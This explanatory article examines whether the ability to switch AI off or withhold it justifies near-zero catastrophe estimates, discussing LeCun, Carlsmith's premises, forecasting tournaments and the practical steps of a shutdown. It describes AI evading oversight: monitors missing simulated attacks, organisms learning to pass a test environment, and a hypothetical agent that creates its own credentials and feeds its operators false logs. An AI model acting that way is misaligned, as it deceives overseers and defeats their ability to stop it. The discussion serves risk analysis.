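# "We could switch it off" and "we would not release it" as grounds for near-zero estimates of AI catastrophe

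## The argument and the people who have made it

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty. The people who give them variously mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a loss of human control over society. Some who put the chance at or near zero think AI will not be capable of such harm in any future worth planning for. Others accept that it may be, but expect people to stop a dangerous system in time by switching it off, containing it, or never releasing it. If all that failed, they expect a regulator or the market to step in.

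The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told the BBC at a Meta event in Paris that any AI will sit in a data centre with an off switch, according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He added that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported both remarks for Fortune, along with a concession that people often omit when they repeat them. LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years.

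### What there is to switch off

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights as they go. The model does nothing until someone loads the file onto computers and runs it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, run in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips with their own power and cooling. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet.

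A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is a model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, often with nobody watching each step. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it. Internal use means running it inside the company, either before release or without ever releasing it.

LeCun's two remarks apply at different stages of a system's development. An off switch acts on a model that is already running, while "You just don't build it" applies before the weights exist. There is also a period between these stages when the weights are on a company's machines, its staff may already be using the model, and the company has yet to decide whether to release it.

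### Four claims

The reassurance contains four separate claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the rest.

1. People can turn the system off. An off switch in this sense is any means of stopping a running system, from cutting the power to revoking its access to accounts and computers. The claim is at its strongest when one considers how much an AI system needs from outside: electricity, chips, cooling and network connections, all of which people own. Pulling the plug also takes no theory of what the system wants.

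2. People can isolate it. Engineers call this containment: they run the system but limit what it can reach. In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, LeCun expected early systems to live in a "sandbox", a closed-off computing environment where their makers could run them or turn them off at will. A more demanding version leaves the AI where it is and guards the things through which it could do harm. A reader replying to *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, argued that if people keep control of the robot factories, armed drones and virus laboratories, no AI ever reaches the step at which it kills anyone.

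3. Developers would decline to build or release it. They live on the same planet as everyone else and have nothing to gain from a machine that turns on its owners. LeCun told The Hub that if AI cannot be safe, "we're just not going to build it".

4. Regulators and markets will catch what developers miss. LeCun offers only the market half of this. "If they're dangerous, people will not want them", he said of AI systems in the same interview, and concluded that only someone with bad intentions has an incentive to build a dangerous one. On regulation he took the opposite side. As Taylor reported, LeCun thought it a mistake to keep research "under lock and key", and on the following day European Union lawmakers approved rules for AI anyway.

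LeCun told The Hub that he expected these measures to have time to work because human-level AI will not be "an event". He expects engineers to first build similar systems that are much less intelligent than people, watch how they behave, and gradually make them smarter. If he is right, somebody will have already tested a weaker version of every dangerous system. The argument depends heavily on this gradual progress, because switching a system off or withholding it helps only if someone knows when to do it.

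LeCun's example of restraint is nuclear propulsion. He told The Hub that people in the 1950s thought seriously about nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and that the American government paid for a large rocket project named Orion, but all of it stopped because it was too dangerous. Orion was a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. It ended largely because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in a 1963 treaty to stop setting off such explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The case shows a society giving up a promising technology for safety, but it is weaker evidence that developers do so unprompted, since governments had to forbid the explosions by treaty.

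### "We will stop" and "there is nothing to stop"

None of the four claims implies that AI could never be dangerous, although that view can lead to the same estimate. In the survey that gave Taylor's article its headline, 58% of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit said that AI could never destroy humanity and that they were "not worried". A chief executive might have answered that way because he or she thought the technology was weak, or was sure that somebody would intervene.

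LeCun's own words sometimes blur the distinction. In April 2023, in a Twitter exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. Taken literally, this rules out anyone deploying an unsafe system by mistake. A reader commenting on the transcript thought the estimate was unreasonably low, but distinguished the position that people will be able to see the threat and will stop from the position that there is no threat. The first position depends on tests that detect danger and institutions able to slow things down, so anyone who holds it should welcome both. The reader thought the real dispute was over how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would halt.

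Two months later, both stories appeared at the Munk Debate in Toronto. On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (existential risk), von Wendt (2023) reported that LeCun saw no such risk because we will keep AI under control, and that Mitchell saw none because the idea is science fiction. Von Wendt says he favoured Bengio and Tegmark, but Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, also reported that Mitchell rejected the risk itself, while LeCun saw none because "we will solve it".

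Byrnes, who also sided with Bengio and Tegmark, compares this with fire. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, because fire departments and fire codes prevent it. An outside observer can fairly call city-wide fire a small problem, but the fire chief, whose work helps keep it small, has to treat it as a very serious one. Similarly, a low estimate like LeCun's already counts the work of people who take the danger seriously, and it stops being true if it persuades them to stop working.

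Besides the four claims, LeCun's confidence rests on his view that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. Orangutans, he says, are clever and have no such wish. He also proposed, in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, to hard-wire objectives into AI systems so that their construction prevents them from producing an output that breaks the guardrails. He told The Hub that "we haven't built" it, "so we don't know if it works". Off switches and restraint would matter little if the design worked, but safety would depend on them if it failed or if companies built something else. LeCun himself called the language models of 2023, which produce text one piece at a time, "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. About a year and a half of that period remains, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are still language models.

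### An old reply

Alan Turing, who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised the idea of cutting the power as early as May 1951, in a BBC radio talk. He said that if machines came to think better than people, we might keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but our species would still feel greatly humbled. In a lecture the same year, he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Speaking to The Hub before the debate, Tegmark cited Turing's 1951 view that loss of control was the most likely outcome.

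In 1960 the journal Science published an exchange that divided along much the same lines as LeCun and Mitchell. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that people can lose control of a machine by reacting too slowly, just as a driver with working brakes can still hit a wall he sees too late. If a machine acts so fast that people cannot judge its actions until they are complete, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Samuel was denying the threat, whereas Wiener's argument applies to anyone who accepts the threat but trusts the off switch, because people may act too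 late even if the machine never resists.

Barack Obama gave the popular version in a 2016 conversation for Wired. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, said that human-level AI would need a dozen or two more breakthroughs, so people could watch for them as they came. Obama joked that you just need somebody close to the power cord, ready to pull it when you see the thing about to happen. The joke contains the whole argument, including the need to see the danger coming.

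Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, placed the safeguard earlier, in testing before use. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he mocked disaster scenarios for assuming engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He argued that engineers develop AI incrementally and test it before use, as they do any other technology. That is a fair answer to stories in which someone hands over everything at once, but a weaker one to stories of a slow handover. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which sums up the popular objection as "Just turn the computer off, bro", imagines companies and armies giving AI systems one job after another because each system performs well. A company that gets scared and shuts its system down merely falls behind its rivals. By the end, the screens that people rely on show false readings, as the Stuxnet worm once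 fed false data to technicians at an Iranian nuclear plant. The scenario is made up and the essay doesn't estimate how likely it is, but nobody in it skips testing in the way that Pinker found absurd.

Donald Trump argued again in September 2026 that people could switch AI off, in a week when several researchers at the AI company Anthropic were warning in public that AI might destroy humanity. The president said of robots that people would "always have something to stop them", adding, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Scribner (2026) quoted the remark in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* and pointed out that powerful systems run across many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull. On 10 September the founder of the website 15.ai, a programmer known as 15, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, because he expected humanity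 always to find ways to intervene.

These remarks span 75 years, and only the earliest include much thought about what the machine might do before someone switches it off. A capable system could have its own reasons to keep people away from the switch. Neither Obama, in his joke, nor Trump, in his remark about a little gear, addresses this objection.

### Aircraft

LeCun's fullest argument for patience is a comparison with jet engines. He said in Paris that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, through long and difficult work that no one could have described in advance. He told TIME that Yudkowsky and those who agree with him talk as if someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and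 hope for the best. He said nobody would do that because it would be stupid.

The comparison rightly suggests that even an expert's failure to imagine how a machine could be safe is poor evidence that it cannot be. It also describes how machines usually become safe, through many rounds of building, breaking and fixing. But TIME's editors added a note to the interview that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could continue despite those deaths because each crash was limited and left investigators alive to find the cause. For AI, the comparison supports confidence about failures of that sort, but not about the failures that estimates of catastrophe concern, which are so large that nobody would be in a position to make the next version.

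### "Less likely than an asteroid"

A chance of doom below 0.01%, or one in 10,000, is often attributed to LeCun. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from April 2024, gives the figure as "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", with no quotation from LeCun and a reference to a list for more. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, keeps a similar list, *List of p(doom) values*, which has the same comparison beside LeCun's name, "less likely than an asteroid".

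LeCun's asteroid comparison goes back at least to the Munk Debate. Von Wendt's table has LeCun putting the risk as low as that of an asteroid wiping us out, and in the discussion below it von Wendt recalls that Tegmark turned this into odds of one in 100 million. If we take the comparison as LeCun's position, the published ceiling of 0.01% is about 10,000 times higher than Tegmark's reading of it. Neither figure specifies a time period, and the chance of an asteroid strike depends heavily on the period considered. The safest reading is that LeCun made a comparison and other people supplied the numbers.

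LeCun's more recent wording is milder. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026), he says that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nuclear war is far more likely to end civilisation than an asteroid is, so this claim is much weaker than his asteroid comparison. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 1% could agree with LeCun and still put the chance of AI doom at 0.1%, ten times the figure usually attributed to him.

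## How safeguards are turned into a near-zero probability

People who trust safeguards rarely show their arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI system, multiplied by the chance that every safeguard then fails. The second number is itself a product of small numbers, one for each safeguard, so it shrinks quickly as safeguards are added.

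Take someone who is quite worried about the technology and puts the chance of a dangerous system at 50%. Three safeguards stand between that system and disaster: containment, an off switch, and a regulator with the power to halt it. Each fails 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, which means that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Then

0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0000625

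or 0.00625%, about one in 16,000. The sum is persuasive because it needs no perfect safeguard. A brake that failed one time in twenty would be a terrible brake, yet three of them in a row turn a coin toss into something that most people would round down to zero.

### When one cause defeats every safeguard

The calculation is right only if the safeguards fail independently. The figure for the off switch should be the chance that it fails given that containment has failed, and the figure for the regulator should be the chance that it fails given that containment and the off switch have both failed. Those chances may be far higher than 5%, since whatever got the system past one safeguard may get it past the rest.

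Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or condition defeats several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup diesel generators. Having several generators helped little because the same water reached most of them.

With AI, the plainest common cause is that nobody notices the danger. The developer then releases the model, its engineers give it whatever access it needs for its work, the person in charge of the off switch has no reason to use it, and the regulator hears nothing. Give this a 2% chance and leave everything else alone:

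0.5 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0101

The result is about 1%, some 160 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 2% chance of a common cause, so adding more safeguards would make almost no difference unless they worked when nobody had noticed anything. Testing the safeguards one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each one's failure rate has only risen from 5% to about 7%. To bring the total down to 0.01%, the ceiling that people often attribute to LeCun, the chance of a common cause would have to be below about one in 13,000. It is hard to see what evidence could support a number that low for a technology this new.

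A false test result is one such common cause. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, which let enough of them pass the test. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any planning by the organisms. If a model passed its safety tests in a similar way, the developer, the regulator and the person at the off switch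 would all be relying on the same wrong result.

### Many systems

The sum so far covers one dangerous system, but if developers can build one they will probably build more. Suppose that the safeguards are excellent and let a catastrophe through only 0.1% of the time for each system. Over 50 systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Each system would need a failure chance below about one in 500,000 to keep the total for all 50 below 0.01%. Carlsmith similarly argues that each decision to deploy a system may add little risk, but the risk adds up over many such decisions by many organisations.

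Here, correlation can lower the probability of catastrophe. If the 50 systems share a design and the same safeguards, they may all turn out safe together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls back towards 0.1%. People may also learn from near misses, making the fiftieth system safer than the first. Both points are fair objections to the 4.9% figure. But a shared design makes a common-cause failure worse, because all 50 systems fail, and people can learn only from the near misses they notice.

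### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used a series of premises to estimate how likely power-seeking AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. Each probability below is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would let them do: 65%.
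2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
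6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the figure unstable, and it ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The safeguards affect premises 2 to 5, but not premise 6 or premise 1, which is about what engineers will be able to do. "You just don't build it" is an objection to premise 2, although strong incentives can exist even where people resist them. Premises 3 and 4 become less likely if developers decline to release a system or if buyers refuse unsafe products. The off switch and containment matter most for premise 5, which depends on whether people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it. Carlsmith calls this correction. In his example of an easy correction, a laboratory sees that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system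 down. Regulators could act on any of premises 2 to 5.

Carlsmith already gave the safeguards substantial credit in reaching his 5% estimate. He writes that if nobody could build planes that stayed in the air, we should expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time, and notes that societies have held back from human cloning and cut back on nuclear power. His answers imply a 35% chance that power-seeking never causes damage on the trillion-dollar scale and, if it does, a 60% chance that people still keep control. It would therefore be a mistake to reduce his estimate again on the ground that someone would switch the system off.

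If premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 stay the same, safeguards would have to reduce the combined probability of premises 4 and 5 from 26% to about 0.05% for the total to reach 0.01%. That is about a 500-fold reduction in an estimate that already includes restraint, testing and correction.

### What the sceptical reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign a probability to each premise, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made the fullest case that a rogue system could be stopped, in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021). He expected such a system to appear in a world already full of other capable AI systems, which would keep it in check much as rivals keep China or Amazon in check. AI also depends on physical chips, so he suggested that if a system ran amok, the US Navy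 could intercept further shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres. He thought societies were, if anything, too cautious about new technology, and pointed out that during a pandemic the authorities had halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

Aschenbrenner thought a common cause was unlikely. He argued that humanity would lose control only if many different AI systems failed in a very correlated way and deceived people together from the start. Carlsmith replied, in comments on the review, that the systems need not cooperate. If nobody has worked out how to build such systems safely, everyone who builds one builds an unsafe one, so the failures are correlated even without coordination. He also doubted that a frightening incident would lead to a worldwide halt, since the system would have to be capable enough to scare every government but too weak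 to succeed. His argument about correlation seems right to me for the systems' flaws but less so for the consequences, because rival systems with the same flaw could still obstruct one another. Carlsmith accepts that this is some comfort.

Aschenbrenner's total was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, but his confidence in correction explains only a small part of the gap. He put premise 5 at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure. Using that 20% in Carlsmith's chain and changing nothing else still gives a total of 2.6%. The rest of the gap comes from premise 6, because he thought an AI that people failed to stop might have tolerable values, and from premise 1, which he put at only 25%. By June 2024 he was calling human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". If premise 1 is taken as certain, his other answers from 2021 give about 2%.

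Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reached 0.4% in his own copy of the questionnaire, also titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He relied on people catching the problem during training. He argued that a system changing from a helpful assistant into one that tries to take over the world would presumably make clumsy attempts first, and that its trainers would notice and penalise them. It is hard to make a plane that is very unlikely to crash but easy to make trousers that are very unlikely to explode, and he thought it an open question which of these safe AI resembles. Carlsmith replied that he worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about their rewarding good behaviour from a system that was biding its time. Garfinkel was less sure that people would refuse to use a dangerous system, and the report's discussion of why they might use one they knew to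 be flawed changed his mind more than any other part.

One anonymous reviewer expected early warnings to prevent serious damage, but doubted that humanity could stop the AI systems once such damage had occurred. The reviewer gave only a 10% chance that power-seeking would ever cause a trillion dollars of damage, and a 90% chance that humanity would lose control if it did. The reviewer's overall estimate of catastrophe was 2%.

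The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, or about one in five million. He put premise 5 at 0.5% because he doubted that humanity could lose power permanently, and premise 3 at 0.1% because he wanted a better argument that such systems would seek power. Raising premise 3 to Carlsmith's 40% would multiply Thorstad's total by 400, to about 0.009%. Much of his near-zero estimate therefore comes from doubt that there would be much power-seeking to stop.

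In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, about the same premises. The table shows their combined answers alongside the others.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 25% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
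| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters' answers come closest to what one would expect from people who accept the danger but trust the safeguards. They thought premises 1 to 3 were more likely than Carlsmith did, but their probabilities for premises 4 and 5 multiply to 1.25%, compared with his 26%. Part of that difference may reflect doubt that the systems would seek power, rather than trust that anyone could stop them. Their final estimate was still 1%, a hundred times 0.01%. In a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070.

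### The forecasting tournaments

A larger exercise had found a similar divide. In a four-stage tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and were rewarded for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure is still 38 times 0.01%, and it excludes scenarios in which people survive but lose control.

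The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 forecasters and experts in the spring of 2023 to find out why such people disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the questions they expected to narrow the gap most was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question is partly about whether AI could be switched off, so at least some of the disagreement was about whether safeguards would work, and evidence could shift it.

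The two groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the figures are not directly comparable with 0.12%. Still, a sceptic who gives such answers expects the danger to come late and does not claim that people will keep AI under control for good.

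By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. These questions did not test whether people would stop a dangerous system, but confidence in safeguards often depends on having years to notice trouble and respond. Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress may have overestimated that time.

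### Long chains of premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this kind, calling the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so the more steps an author lists, the lower the product. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve multiply to 7%, even if the twelve describe the same events in more detail. Each probability should also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to imagine properly. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, that is evidence about how well people can stop them, and the estimate for the next step should take it into account. A catastrophe might also occur by a route that skips a step, for instance if a system escapes from a laboratory that never meant to deploy it.

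The superforecasters' answers may be an example. Their group figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, about five times as high. This gap could arise without bias, because averages or medians calculated separately for each premise need not multiply to the group's overall figure.

The objection also applies to a list of safeguards. Each time a person thinks of another safeguard and gives it a 5% chance of failure, their estimate falls by a factor of twenty, even though they have learned nothing new about AI. Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave the highest total, thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, so he would apply the long chain of conditions to survival instead of catastrophe.

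Carlsmith accepted that long chains of premises can mislead but still thought they were worth using. Some events require several things to happen, which a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion can overlook, and a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it in reverse, as the chance that things go well. The agreement only weakly supports the figure, because he had long been thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

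## What turning an AI system off requires

Stopping an AI model can be as simple as LeCun and Obama suggested. If a company runs the model on its own servers, an engineer can cut their power or disconnect them from the network. "You literally unplug a cable", says Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) quotes him as calling a local cut-off "technically trivial", and reports his view that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. But Vermeer also calls stopping a system worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do", and he thinks companies have poor incentives to use a switch even where one would be easy to build.

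Pulling the plug is only one part of a shutdown. People have to:

1. notice that something is wrong;
2. decide to stop the system;
3. have the authority and the access to stop it;
4. reach every running copy;
5. bear the cost of losing the service.

If each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the whole shutdown to work 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, and Yudkowsky's objection to long chains applies to them too. Still, being sure about the cable is not enough to be sure that the whole shutdown would work.

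*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a meeting with officials at Britain's Foreign Office, lists six properties that make a system hard to stop. Enough of any one property is sufficient. The table matches the properties to the five steps.

| Property | Meaning | Steps it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power or does damage faster than people can react | Noticing, deciding |
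| Imperceptibility | People overlook its growing power, or know about the power but overlook the harm it will do | Noticing |
| Robustness | The system keeps working when some of its parts fail | Reaching every copy |
| Dependence | Other things that people value break when it stops | Deciding, bearing the cost |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, persuasion or legal protection shield it from attempts to stop it | Authority and access |
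| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Reaching every copy |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its own faulty software. The software had no goals and did nothing to stay on. Knight owned the computers and had a strong reason to hurry, because the delay was ruinously expensive.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they added up to what the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting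 that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician installed it on only seven of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

The events of 1 August went as follows:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.
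- When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders.
- Senior staff saw a large volume of shares piling up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind under the heavy load. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.
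- Engineers searched for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, the program had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC's 2013 settlement announcement.

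Knight Capital could stop the program, but the SEC found that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system while it was running.

Someone who trusts off switches can fairly reply that the fixes were simple. A second technician could have checked the installation, and an automatic limit could have halted the orders. Knight already had automatic cut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups, and the switch worked once people used it. But Knight had received a warning less than a year earlier, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight responded to such events too narrowly, by preventing only a repeat of the same fault.

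### Noticing and deciding

People can notice an obvious fault without a special test, as they did when ChatGPT began giving users nonsensical answers in February 2024. Its developer, OpenAI, still took hours to fix the problem.

Harmful activity is much harder to detect when it looks like ordinary work. Developers now use AI models to watch other models, but these monitors miss a great deal. Scribner reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results are a poor guide to how often monitors miss everyday faults. They matter more for a system that hides what it is doing, which is the case that most worries people who expect a catastrophe.

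It may be unclear who or what is behind an attack, even when the attack itself is obvious. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Officials who don't yet know which system is responsible can make little use of an off switch.

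People who notice a problem may still hesitate to switch the system off. Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying, "The problem is, there are people involved." They may have to decide before they have all the facts, and stopping a useful system disrupts the company's operations and hurts its competitive position. The company takes those losses even if the alarm is false, while much of the harm from a real problem may fall on people outside the company. This is why Vermeer says that the incentives are "just not aligned".

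A company can make hesitation less dangerous by making a pause the default. OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Scribner reports that an AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. Thirty minutes is a short time for an investigation, but it is two-thirds of the time Knight took.

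Automatic shutdown has a good record in other industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. Breaking the connection between the systems ends that kind of accident. But an AI working against its operators can adapt, so the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, kept in place until people have confirmed that the threat is gone.

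The comparison with industry best supports relying on an off switch when accidents have measurable warning signs. A chemical plant must shut down when its pressure exceeds a set limit. Developers have no equally dependable measurement for deciding when to shut down an AI system that behaves well while people are watching.

### Authority and access

The simplest case is a developer that runs its own model in its own data centre. It can stop the program, revoke the accounts the model uses, or turn off the machines. Companies that use agents can buy similar controls. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

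Often one company develops the model, another adapts it, a third owns the building and a fourth supplies the network connection. Feldgoise and colleagues note that each possible cut-off point has an owner, who may not be the developer. Before officials can order a shutdown, they need to know where the trouble is coming from, which cut-off point would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that point, and how to check that the shutdown worked.

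*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American officials could do if the companies did not act. It concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the electricity quickly. The realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts.

They illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it in rented space at a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can access, and it gives the firm false activity logs. The model's developer doesn't control the adapted agent or its hardware. The firm does, but its monitoring shows nothing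 wrong.

Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could itself produce a common-cause failure like this one by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or compromising the computers that would carry it out.

Cutting the electricity from outside may also be slow to take effect, because data centres have their own backup power. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb) reports that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days. Backup power is an obstacle to a shutdown only when the people inside the building are unwilling or unable to turn off the generators too.

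### Reaching every copy

Finding every copy of a model is easy when it runs only on a known set of machines. But engineers try hard to make sure that no single failure can stop an important service. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that they explicitly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. The reliability that customers value also makes the whole system harder to stop deliberately.

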